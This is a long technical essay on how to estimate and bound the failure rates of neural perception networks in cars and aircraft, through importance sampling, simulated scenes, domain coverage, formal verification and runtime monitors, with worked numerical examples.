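Suppose that the wet-road scene has a probability of 1 in 100,000 in use, that the detector misses the person in 2% of such scenes, and that it makes no other errors. Its true failure rate is then 2 in 10 million. If engineers simulate 10,000 scenes and make half of them wet-road scenes, the detector misses the person in about 100. Each miss has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.00002/10,000, which matches the true rate. Random sampling would need 500 million scenes to produce 100 misses, 50,000 times as many.

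However, this speed-up applies only to failures the engineers had in mind. The other half of the test is 5,000 ordinary scenes without a failure, and by the 3/n rule the detector could still be misreading up to 6 in 10,000 such scenes, which is 3,000 times the estimated failure rate. The estimate also leaves out any scenes to which Q gives zero probability.

An error in P also causes a proportional error in the estimated failure rate. If the wet-road scene is five times as common in use as the engineers assume, the true failure rate is five times their estimate.

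The dilemma therefore remains for scenes that nobody has thought of. Willers and colleagues recommend targeted tests for foreseeable problems and randomly collected field data for the rest, which they think testers can find only by chance.

### Accelerated tests in traffic

Researchers have used this idea extensively for the behaviour of surrounding cars. Sun and colleagues define the probability of a traffic scenario as the probability of the opening situation multiplied by the probability of every later action and its result. Testers can change only the actions of the surrounding cars. To recover the real crash rate, they would have to weight each scenario by the product of the ratios P/Q for all of these actions. If 50 actions in a row are each twice as likely in the test as in real traffic, the weight is 2^−50, or about 10^−15. With weights this uneven, a few scenarios can dominate the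 estimate.

In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding cars only on safety-critical moments. They tested a real car on tracks among simulated vehicles and reported that the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic, without biasing the result. This strongly supports using the method to test driving decisions. The result does not carry over directly to misreadings, because the danger came from how the simulated cars drove, not how they looked to a camera.

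Sun and colleagues designed their earlier method to find weaknesses, and it is useful for that. The surrounding cars always take the action that the learned policy rates as most likely to lead to a crash. Every other action has a probability of zero in the test, so no weighting can recover the real crash rate.

### Scenes from generative models

Generative models can produce scenes that a fleet has never recorded. In February 2026, Waymo adopted a world model, a network that generates a simulated environment and updates it as the car drives through it. The model builds on Google's Genie 3 and produces lidar data as well as images. Engineers can control the car's actions and the layout of the scene, or describe the conditions in words. They can also use the model to turn a dashcam or phone video into a simulation. Waymo has used it to simulate snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, tornadoes and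 elephants.

Language models can also propose the scenes. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, had one model write layouts for a simulated robot, which had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. A second model criticised each layout, the first revised it, and the simulator ran it. If the robot succeeded in 45 or fewer of 50 attempts, collided more than 24 times or visited less than 75% of the tiles on average, the first model wrote similar layouts. Otherwise it wrote different ones.

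Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these generated layouts with two sets of 512 random ones, and the robot failed more often on the generated layouts. In one of the hardest, which had a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, the robot collided 89 times in 50 attempts. The text descriptions helped the researchers see what difficult layouts had in common.

The experiment tested navigation with a simple seven-beam distance sensor, so it gives no direct evidence about image networks. Some failures may also have come from inputs outside the training distribution, because the robot had trained with obstacles of a single size and the test layouts included obstacles up to three times as large.

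Generated scenes, such as an elephant from a world model or an obstacle cluster from a language model, have no known probability P(x). Engineers can fix the failures these scenes reveal, but they can't estimate a failure rate from them without knowing how to weight each scene. If half of the generated scenes cause an error, the system could be dangerous, or the generator could be good at finding scenes that cause errors.

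### Does a network err on simulated images as it does on real ones?

A simulated test can give the wrong failure rate however many scenes it contains. If the detector misses 2% of simulated people on wet roads but 10% of real ones, the estimated failure rate is five times too low, and simulating more scenes makes the estimate more precise without correcting it. Willers and colleagues stress that developers have to show that synthetic data is valid, which they call "a highly non-trivial problem". An image can look realistic to a person and still differ from real images in ways that affect a network.

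The people who checked edited street scenes for *ExceptionDrive* accepted nearly all of them, but their approval is weak evidence that a network would respond to a real hazard as it does to an edited one.

A better test would rebuild recorded scenes in the simulator and run the same network on both versions. Before anyone could rely on the simulator for rare scenes, the network would have to fail on mostly the same scenes in both versions, not just at a similar rate. Suppose it misses a person in 20 of 1,000 real images and in 20 of the simulated copies. If the misses were unrelated, the network would fail on both versions of fewer than one scene on average. The simulator would then give the right error rate but wouldn't help predict which scenes are dangerous.

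Even if a simulator closely matches recorded scenes, engineers can't check it on the scenes that most need simulating, because those have no recordings. They have to assume that if it reproduces the network's errors in ordinary rain, it also does so for glare on a wet road, or for a tornado, which is even less like the scenes they can check.

Using a simulator to show that failures are rare requires much better evidence of its accuracy than using it to find failures. Hodge and colleagues cite evidence that even crude simulations can reveal faults in a robot's navigation. Once engineers have found a suspicious scene, they can often stage it with real objects and see whether the failure recurs. If a simulated test produces no failures, they have no suspicious scene to check this way and must rely on the simulator's accuracy.

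Staging rare scenes can also bound the miss rate without simulated images. If a detector finds a dark-clothed dummy on a wet test track under a low sun in all of 300 independent trials, its miss rate for such scenes is below 1% with 95% confidence. If one image in 100,000 shows such a scene, that bound means at most one miss of this kind in 10 million images. Random sampling would take about 30 million images to show the same. But independent trials are hard to stage, and 300 runs with the same dummy, coat and stretch of road may provide little more evidence than one.

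## Can tests or proofs cover every input in the domain?

Engineers can try to check a detector's whole domain rather than estimate how often it errs. They can divide the domain into small cells and test every cell, or prove mathematically that the network is right throughout a region. EASA already asks for test data that cover the whole operational design domain (ODD).

### Cells, pairs and triples

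Engineers split a domain into cells by listing its parameters, dividing each into a few values, and treating each combination of values as one cell. If a street domain has 20 parameters, such as road surface, sun height and clothing, with five values each, it has 5^20 cells, or about 9.5 × 10^13. A simulator running a thousand scenes per second would need about 3,000 years to visit each cell once.

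Combinatorial testing covers smaller combinations instead. In pairwise testing, every value of each parameter has to appear at least once with every value of every other parameter. Twenty parameters form 190 pairs with 25 combinations each, so there are only 4,750 pairs of values to cover. Each test scene fixes all 20 parameters and covers 190 of these pairs at once. A random scene contains any given pair of values with a probability of 1/25, so the average number of pairs missing from 208 random scenes is

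4,750 × (24/25)^208 ≈ 0.98

Since the average number missed is below one, at least one set of 208 scenes misses none. A carefully designed set can be much smaller, but it needs at least 25 scenes.

Pairwise testing can miss failures that depend on three or more parameters. These four scenes cover every pair of values for three parameters with two values each:

| Road | Sun | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | High | Light |
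| Dry | Low | Dark |
| Wet | High | Dark |
| Wet | Low | Light |

The set contains scenes with a wet road and a low sun, a wet road and a dark coat, and a low sun and a dark coat, but none with all three. A detector that misses the person only when all three occur together would pass. Engineers could instead cover all 142,500 triples of values for the 20 parameters, which would take at least 125 scenes, but the tests could still miss a failure that depends on four parameters.

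### Removing cells that do not matter

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, keep the full combinations and try to reduce their number. Their method, developed at the German Aerospace Center, has five steps:

1. **Grouping.** Engineers merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and check that the merger hides no difference that matters for safety.
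2. **Dependencies.** They work out how the remaining parameters depend on one another, from physics where possible and otherwise from data.
3. **Constraints.** They remove combinations that are impossible or not critical.
4. **Binning.** They divide each parameter into bins, with finer bins where it matters more for safety.
5. **Coverage.** They count the cells that contain at least one executed scenario, and write new scenarios for the empty cells until none are left.

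The team applied the method to VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its state consists of the other aircraft's relative altitude (100 bins), the vertical speed of each aircraft (32 bins each), the time to closest approach (60 bins) and the previous advisory (9 values). Multiplying these counts gives 55,296,000 cells.

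Most of the reduction came from dropping two variables. The other aircraft flew level in every scenario, and the team did not treat the previous advisory as part of the encounter's geometry. With one bin for each of these variables, 192,000 cells remained.

The constraints then removed another 60%. Two aircraft are in conflict if they come within 100 feet of each other vertically at the closest approach. The aircraft with VerticalCAS can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. With t seconds left, a conflict is therefore possible only if the altitude difference is at most

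h_max(t) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 53.3 ft/s · t)

Stefani and colleagues removed all cells above this limit, as well as encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 cells.

The existing data comprised 1.97 million recorded states, but these fell into only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells and 2,001 of the final 76,416 cells, or 2.6%. This low coverage is unsurprising because the scenarios were not designed for coverage, but it shows that a dataset's size is a poor guide to its coverage.

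Stefani and colleagues say the reduction preserves all safety-relevant combinations, but this depends on their assumptions. If the other aircraft can also climb or descend at full speed, the whole altitude range becomes relevant from 13 seconds before the closest approach, instead of 26. If the network's advice also depends on the previous advisory, testing one of the nine values leaves the other eight untested. If the network wrongly told a pilot to reverse course while the aircraft were safely separating, a test without such encounters would not reveal the error.

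Applying the method to a pedestrian detector would be much harder. VerticalCAS has five state variables and no images, and simple kinematics determine which states can lead to a conflict, whereas no comparable formula links clothing to glare. The method covers parameters such as the type of clothing only if engineers can place their values on a scale. When dependencies between parameters come from data, the method lets engineers remove very improbable combinations if the regulator agrees, but those could be the rare scenes that a pedestrian detector misses.

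Coverage also depends on who writes the list of parameters. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) derives the list step by step from a description of the whole system and its operating conditions. For an airborne collision avoidance system, the resulting domain was more detailed than earlier ones for the same use. The same test data could therefore fully cover one team's domain and leave large gaps in another's.

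### What one passed test shows

A single scenario is enough to mark a cell as covered, even if the network would fail elsewhere in the cell. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage "necessary but not sufficient for safety". If a network misreads 10% of the inputs in a cell, one random test still passes 90% of the time. By the 3/n rule, bounding the failure rate at 1% takes about 300 failure-free tests per cell, or about 23 million for 76,416 cells.

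A network can also fail on an input very close to one it passed. In the rendered scenes by Madan and colleagues, moving the camera by about 2% of its range was often enough to cause an error, so a cell that spans a tenth of the range could easily contain both the view that passed and the view that failed.

The parameters that engineers name may not be those that affect the network. Identifying one of 9.5 × 10^13 cells takes 47 bits, but even a colour image of 52 × 52 pixels has 64,896 bits. Anything missing from the engineers' list, such as a parked van behind the pedestrian, can vary freely within a cell, and the network may respond to it. Stefani and colleagues also distinguish coverage of the parameters from coverage of the network's internal representation, where similar inputs can be far apart and different ones close together.

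A cell may also count as covered because of a data error. Kaakai and colleagues call data that fall inside the domain through an error, such as a wrong unit, "inliers". If someone records an altitude of 1,000 metres as 1,000 feet, the wrong cell counts as tested, and the value looks ordinary.

### Weighting cells by how often they occur

Instead of marking each cell as covered or not, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, estimate an error rate for it. Let Op_i be the probability that the next input falls into cell i, and λ_i the share of inputs in that cell that the network misreads. The overall error rate is then

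λ = Σ Op_i · λ_i

Suppose a domain has three cells:

| Cell | Probability | Misread in the cell | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Wet road, other scenes | 9.99% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Wet road, low sun, dark coat | 0.01% | 50% | 0.005% |

The total is about 0.195%, and the cell in which the detector misses half the people contributes only a fortieth of it. Engineers therefore also need to account for how dangerous each error is. They can use the model to count safety-critical errors, such as reading a red light as green, separately.

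To estimate λ_i, the team samples random points in the cell and counts the wrong answers. This requires each cell to have one correct label. Checking only that the answer stays constant would not be enough, because a network that always outputs "dog" would pass. In common image datasets, images with different labels are at least 2r apart, and r is typically three to seven times the largest per-pixel change that robustness researchers consider. If the cells are smaller than r, the team assumes that each has only one correct label.

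The model also assumes that the data represent the conditions of use, that the estimates for different cells are independent, and that inputs are spread evenly within each cell. The most questionable assumption is that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. In cells without data, the team treats the network's majority answer as correct, so a cell that the network misclassifies completely would count as error-free.

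This may have distorted the results. In an example with two input variables and 250 × 250 cells, the model estimated an error rate of 0.49%, but the test error was 1.8%. On another dataset with sparse training data, the estimate was 0.83% and the test error was 8.0%. If the data represent the conditions of use, the test error estimates the same quantity, so the model's figures look much too low. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks being robust on such simple data, but wrong labels for empty cells seem at least as likely a cause.

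(The upper confidence limits may be too low as well. The limit should be the estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations. With the reported variance of 0.000004, that would be about 0.88% for the first example, but the paper gives 0.49%. The two agree only if the figure labelled as the variance is really the standard deviation.)

For images, there are too many cells to evaluate them all. A photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values, so even halving each value's range gives more than 10^924 cells. The team therefore compressed each photograph to 16 numbers with a trained encoder, divided this smaller space into cells, and evaluated only the 23,000 most probable ones. At 6.74 seconds per cell, this takes about 43 hours. The estimated error rate was 23.4%, compared with a test error of 8.5%. The estimate was probably higher partly because the team also tested small pixel changes around each image,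 many of which no camera would produce.

Evaluating only the most probable cells leaves out the rare inputs. Zhao and colleagues suggest evaluating enough cells to cover, for example, 99% of the probability and assuming that the network misreads everything else. This assumption is suitably cautious, but it adds one percentage point to the estimated error rate. To support a claim of one error in a million inputs, the evaluated cells would have to cover more than 99.9999% of the probability.

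Random sampling inside a cell can also miss errors that only a deliberate search would find. Zhao and colleagues note that formal verification could replace the sampling. A verifier proves a statement about every input in a region.

### How a verifier bounds a network's output

Suppose a detector correctly finds a person in an image, and that x is a change in brightness between −1 and 1, where 1 is the largest change permitted. The network has two neurons:

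a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x)

Its score for "person", minus the score for the strongest alternative, is

s = 1.5 − a − b

If s stays above zero for every permitted x, no such change can make the network miss the person.

The simplest form of bound propagation passes intervals through the network. Since x lies between −1 and 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so s is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound doesn't prove that s is positive, because the calculation allows a and b to both be 1, which is impossible.

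Better verifiers track how each neuron depends on x by bounding its output with straight lines. Between −1 and 1, max(0, x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. These two bounds sum to 1 for every x, so s is at least 0.5, which completes the proof.

In a deep network, the linear bounds get looser with each layer and may be inconclusive. If they are, the verifier splits the problem into cases. In the example, if x is positive, b is zero and s = 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. The negative case works the same way.

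A complete verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found an input that violates the property. If the score s were 0.8 − a − b, for example, it would find x = 1, where s is −0.2. An incomplete verifier may stop without an answer. In practice, a complete one may also fail to give an answer because it runs out of time. Each neuron that can be either on or off in the region can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

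### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the inside of the network. Engineers add random noise to many copies of an image, run the network on each copy and take the majority answer. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the majority answer has probability p, that answer stays the same for every image within a Euclidean distance of

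R = σ · z(p)

where z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Noisy copies that produce a different answer have a total probability of 1 − p. In the worst case, they all lie beyond a flat boundary at distance R, and an attacker has to move the image that far before they make up half of the copies.

The guarantee is statistical because engineers estimate p from a sample. If the network gives the same answer for all of 1,000 noisy copies, p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, R is 0.62. If 100,000 copies all gave the same answer, R would increase only to 0.95. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a distance of 0.62 spread evenly over all 150,528 values changes each value by only 0.4/255.

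Smoothing works for networks of any size because it only requires running them. But the guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, so a car would have to run its detector many times on every image. Smoothing also doesn't guarantee that the majority answer is correct. If the detector outputs "no person" for most noisy copies of the wet-road scene, smoothing certifies that answer.

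### What verifiers could prove by 2026

An annual competition compares verifiers on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. The 2026 results cover 13 tools on 30 sets of problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The previous competition had 25 sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The table shows how the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, did on image networks.

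| Network | Permitted change | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs, 138 million parameters | One pixel to all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduced YOLOv2 detector, 52 × 52 pixels | Pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| ResNet, small photographs, 3.6 million parameters | Pixel changes | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Metaroom, indoor objects, up to 7.4 million parameters | Camera shifts of about 0.01 mm or turns of 0.00025° | 93 | 6 | 1 |
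| Vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters | 1/255 per pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign networks, up to 1.8 million parameters | 1 to 15 per pixel, probably out of 255 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard a proof will be. VGG16 is about 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, but the verifier settled all of the VGG16 problems and left 38% of the transformer problems undecided. When only a few pixels of an image can change, most neurons probably stay either on or off, so the verifier has few cases to consider. Transformers also contain functions that are harder to bound.

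The shares of problems proved don't measure how robust the networks are, because the people who proposed the problems filtered them first. For the vision transformers, they removed images on which an attack succeeded and most of those that were easy to verify.

The YOLOv2 result is the most relevant to pedestrian detection, but the network is much simpler than a car's detector. If its 52-pixel-wide input spanned a 60-degree view, a person half a metre wide would be one pixel wide at a distance of 25 metres. The verified property requires at least one box to identify the same object with enough confidence, but it doesn't rule out additional false boxes.

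The traffic sign networks classify 82% to 96% of German test signs correctly, but no tool proved any of their 45 robustness properties. These properties cover only nine images, each with five limits on the pixel change. For a Collins Aerospace network with about 1.2 million input values, the winning tool refuted all six properties.

Networks trained to be easy to verify lose accuracy. One such network classified 57.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the verifier proved that it would still classify 35.5% of all the images correctly under any pixel changes of up to 8/255. The most robust adversarially trained network in Bunzel's comparison was far more accurate both with and without an attack, but its accuracy under attack is not proven.

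A low certified accuracy can also reflect the limits of the verifier. With changes of up to 2/255, widening the network lowered certified accuracy from 66.0% to 60.3%. But the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images for the wider network, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one, so the wider network might be more robust. Across six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks remained undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

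Verifiers are software and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or the problem was built with a known answer. One tool reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. No tool found a counterexample to any of them, but that doesn't confirm the extra proofs.

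Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so the deployed network may behave differently from the verified one very close to a decision boundary. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions could require tools to output proofs that others can check.

### From given images to the whole domain

Verifiers can prove properties across large parts of a domain when the inputs are a few physical quantities. ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system, uses networks with five inputs, and the best tools proved 139 of its 186 properties and refuted the other 47. Each property concerns a range of aircraft states that engineers can write as limits on the inputs.

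Engineers can't write a formal condition on the pixels that is true exactly when an image contains a pedestrian. A proof that a detector finds the person in every image with a pedestrian would need this condition. Anyone who had it could use it as the detector instead of training a network.

Verifiers therefore usually start from a given image x with a known label y, and prove a statement about its neighbourhood:

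h(x') = y for every x' with |x'_i − x_i| ≤ ε at every pixel i

A local robustness proof shows that a network's prediction stays the same for every input in a small neighbourhood of one image. Even thousands of these proofs leave most of the domain uncovered, because a natural change as small as slight dimming takes an image out of its neighbourhood. Each proof also needs an image at the centre of the neighbourhood, so if the data contain nothing like a wet-road scene, there is no image to build a proof around.

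The Metaroom problems limit the camera's movement instead of choosing a pixel limit directly, which is closer to what happens on a road. But a camera shift of up to 0.01 millimetres in either direction covers only 0.02 millimetres. It would take 50,000 such proofs to cover one metre of forward movement, a distance that a car at 50 km/h travels in 0.07 seconds. Combining this with one degree of rotation would take 100 million proofs, all for a single object in a static scene. (The team behind Metaroom has also developed versions of randomised smoothing for camera movement.)

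### Using a generative model as the specification

A generative model can provide the missing description of the images. Its generator, G, turns a few numbers z into an image, and engineers connect its output to the perception network h. The verifier treats both as one large network and proves that

h(G(z)) = y(z) for every z in Z

where Z is the permitted range of the numbers and y(z) is the correct answer for them. The proof then covers a whole family of images, with no need for a given image at its centre.

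Three sets of problems in the 2026 competition use this approach. In one, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for other variation in the scene. The best tools proved 59 of 60 properties and refuted the other. But these properties only require that the controller's output stay close to a simpler, piecewise linear approximation, not that the aircraft stay on the taxiway.

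Another set is closer to perception. A generator produces images of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and a second network estimates that distance from the image. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, the distance and four numbers for the surroundings. The best tools proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. The second network was trained with the generator, so a proof shows only that the two agree with each other, not that a car's own detector would estimate the distance correctly.

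In the remaining set, a generator shears handwritten digits, and the verifier checks whether a classifier still recognises them. The best tools proved 64 of 72 properties and refuted the other 8. Shearing is a realistic change, but it is only one kind, and each proof still starts from a given digit.

All these proofs concern generated images. They apply to a camera's images only if the generator can produce every image the camera might record, along with the correct answer. No generator reproduces real images exactly, so engineers would have to prove the property for every image within a small distance ε of each generated image. A real image is then covered if it lies within ε of a generated image with the same correct answer. The network's error rate can't exceed the share of real images not covered.

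Engineers can estimate the share of real images that a proof covers only by sampling. If the proof covers all 3,000 images in an independent sample, the 3/n rule puts the uncovered share at no more than 1 in 1,000, with about 95% confidence. If the detector makes no errors on the same 3,000 images, the same bound applies to its error rate without a proof.

The proof could still save a great deal of testing after a software update. The check on the 3,000 images concerns the generator, so engineers only need to repeat the proof when the network changes, as long as they haven't used the same images to improve the generator. Verifiers must also be able to handle the margin ε, which lets every pixel vary and makes the proof much harder than one with four or five free inputs.

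Rare scenes remain the main weakness because the generator, like the decoders that Stutz and colleagues trained, is probably worst at producing the kinds of image its training data lack. A check on 3,000 images is unlikely to reveal this, since there is a 97% chance that none of them shows a wet-road scene.

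## Can a system notice that it is misreading an in-distribution input?

A misreading that no test or proof has ruled out does less harm if the vehicle detects it in time. A runtime monitor assesses whether the network's output can be trusted during operation. It has no annotations to compare the output with, so it needs another signal that tends to accompany errors.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

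- The domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the operational design domain.
- The distribution monitor measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training data.
- The model monitor compares the network's internal values for each detected runway with the ranges recorded for correct detections.

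All three monitors can miss an error. The aircraft may be where it should be, and the image may have ordinary brightness and contrast. If the network then fails to detect the runway, the model monitor has no detection whose internal values it could check. Engineers could have a missing detection trigger an alarm here, because the domain requires a fully visible runway. That rule would not work for pedestrian detection, because a street image without pedestrians is normal.

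### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Much of the research on monitors concerns out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike the training data. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 unfamiliar images, of which the network misreads 100, and 9,000 familiar ones, of which it misreads 90. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones would perform this task perfectly, but it would catch only 100 of the 190 errors and would also flag 900 images that the network had read correctly. It would miss the other 90 errors because it is designed to accept familiar images.

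Ferreira and colleagues report that most out-of-distribution detection methods raise many false alarms and miss many failures when researchers judge them by how well they detect the network's errors. They recommend judging monitors this way, which requires only relabeling the existing test images.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that many of these methods measure whether an input produces atypical internal features or an unconfident prediction, rather than measuring unfamiliarity directly. In the wet-road scene, glare might make the network produce much the same features as it would for an empty wet road. The features would then be typical and the prediction confident, so the monitor would accept the image.

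### Confidence scores and ensembles

The easiest signal to obtain is the network's own confidence score. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the network is right. For example, 80% of predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct. Engineers often correct an overconfident classifier by dividing its raw outputs by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. With two classes and raw outputs of 4 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 98% to 88%. But with two classes, the correction doesn't change how predictions rank by confidence, so the corrected scores are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

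Calibration also compares confidence only with average accuracy, so a calibrated detector's errors can all fall on one kind of input. Suppose a detector is 99.9% confident that each of a million image regions contains no person. If 1,000 of them do contain one, the detector is perfectly calibrated, even if all 1,000 show dark-clothed people on wet roads.

*TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring lidar-based detectors, notes that a missed object may leave no candidate detection whose confidence a monitor could check. Ferreira and colleagues found that confidence-based methods show promise for detecting unfamiliar objects and changed conditions but seem to do worse at finding actual errors.

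An ensemble runs several networks on the same input and raises an alarm when their outputs differ. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that requires training only one network, runs that network several times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and measures how much the output varies. Both methods take more computing time than a single run, and neither detects an error that all the runs share. If every network in an ensemble was trained on data without the wet-road scene, they may all miss the person and classify the road as empty.

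### Recognising corner cases from the training data

Schmidt and colleagues define corner cases by the training data, and their recogniser has a separate branch for each of their two types. One branch looks for unfamiliar objects. It uses a segmentation network that gives every pixel an amount of evidence for each of K classes. The uncertainty of a pixel is

u = K / (κ₁ + … + κ_K)

where each κ is 1 plus the evidence for that class. With no evidence, u is 1. With 19 classes and 100 units of evidence for "road", it is 19/119, or 0.16. Schmidt and colleagues used two existing networks for this branch, U3HS and Prior2Former, which picked out a frisbee and a bear in example pictures. The branch could still miss the person on the wet road if the network finds plenty of evidence for "road" where they are standing.

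The other branch looks for changes to the whole image, such as fog. It averages each channel of the network's internal representation over the image to get one list of numbers. It then measures how far this list is from its 50th nearest neighbour among the training images' lists, or how probable it is under a mixture of normal distributions fitted to those lists.

The training images came from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes without bad weather. The table shows how well the mixture version distinguished unfamiliar images from ordinary Cityscapes images. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and the last column gives the false alarm rate when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images.

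| Unfamiliar images | AUC | Ordinary images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC (fog, rain, snow and night) | 0.999 | 0.3% |
| A2D2 (a minor change of domain) | 0.999 | 0.6% |
| Indian Driving Dataset | 0.998 | 0.8% |
| Cityscapes with added rain | 0.991 | 4.5% |
| Cityscapes with dense added fog | 0.985 | 7.0% |
| Cityscapes with medium added fog | 0.872 | 44.8% |
| Cityscapes with light added fog | 0.678 | 84.3% |

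These results are excellent except on light and medium fog. A simpler method, which averages the uncertainty of all pixels, did far worse. With U3HS, its AUC on the Indian images was 0.10, which means the network was usually more certain about them than about familiar images.

Some of the near-perfect scores may come from differences between cameras. The three datasets with the highest scores weren't recorded with the Cityscapes camera, whereas the rain and fog were added to Cityscapes images. All these images are out-of-distribution for a network trained only in good weather, so the scores don't measure how many ordinary Cityscapes scenes the network misreads without raising an alarm.

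Schmidt and colleagues argue that fog that is hard to detect also does little harm. Prior2Former's segmentation score (mean overlap with the correct regions) was 75.8% in light fog, 73.6% in medium fog and 68.5% in dense fog. The researchers report absolute correlations above 0.92 between segmentation quality and how easily the recogniser detects the fog, but they used only three fog levels. The correlations also use averages for each level, so they can't show whether the recogniser flags the particular images that the network misreads.

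Their other test casts doubt on the argument. They added fog to Lost & Found, a dataset of small obstacles on roads, and measured how well the networks marked the obstacles as unfamiliar. With a threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels, U3HS wrongly marked 26% of the other pixels in clear images and 45% in the lightest fog. The whole-image branch barely detected this fog, with an AUC of 0.605. Prior2Former wrongly marked only 15% to 18% throughout, so the effect of light fog evidently depends on the network.

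Averaging over the whole image also hides small changes. Schmidt and colleagues pasted white boxes into images to imitate sensor faults, but excluded boxes smaller than 0.7% of the image because the recogniser did not detect them reliably. A person 30 metres away fills only about 0.15% of an image that has a 60-degree horizontal field of view and is twice as wide as it is high.

### Consistency over time and between sensors

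A monitor can raise an alarm when a detection flickers or its label keeps changing, because a real car does not disappear for a tenth of a second. This check might have flagged the changing labels in the Tempe crash or the unstable scores caused by flashing emergency lights.

*Failing to Learn* (2017) used a tracker and a pair of stereo cameras to find cars that a detector had missed. A missing detection is probably an error if the detector finds the car in the frames before and after, or in the other camera's image. But if the detector misses an object in every frame from both cameras, as it might with the person on the wet road, its output is consistent and this method cannot find the error.

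Comparing the output with another type of sensor can help reveal such constant errors. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that compares the shapes in a segmented camera image with lidar points. If the lidar measures an upright surface where the network reports flat road, one of them must be wrong. This check can catch errors in geometry but not in meaning, since a few distance measurements can't confirm that the network read a traffic sign correctly.

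### Learning to predict failures

Engineers can also train a second network to predict when the perception network will fail. They run the perception network on labelled images, record its mistakes, and train the second network on those records. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) uses this method to predict when a detector will miss a person, adding knowledge from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. The foundation model is meant to reveal failures where the detector's own features look normal. Missing these failures is the main weakness of the other monitors.

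Finding enough failures to learn from is difficult. If a detector misreads one frame in 100,000, a million labelled frames contain about ten misreadings, and these may have little in common.

Engineers can produce as many adversarial failures as they like. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector to an image classifier and trained the detector on 45,000 photographs and an attacked copy of each. It also recognised attacks similar to or weaker than the one used in training. An attacker who knows the detector can try to fool both networks at once, so the team also trained the detector against such attackers.

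However, the detector learns to recognize the traces of engineered noise. Madan and colleagues caused errors in rendered scenes just by moving the camera slightly. Those images contain no added noise, so a detector of this kind would probably accept them.

A general-purpose model could also check the output, but what it reports depends on its instructions. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave language models 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding. GPT-4o mentioned the second finding in 8% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and in nearly all cases when asked for every significant finding. The effect was weaker in driving scenarios.

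In a separate test with 24 scenarios, an independent model that was asked an open question restored every omitted finding. Even 24 successes out of 24 would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 12%. Pointing out a danger already described in a text is also much easier than noticing a dark figure in glare.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a network misreads one frame in 100,000, and a monitor catches 95% of these misreadings but wrongly flags 1% of good frames. The probability that an alarm is right is

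0.95 × 0.00001 / (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 1/1,050

At ten frames per second, the monitor would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average, and a correct one about every three hours.

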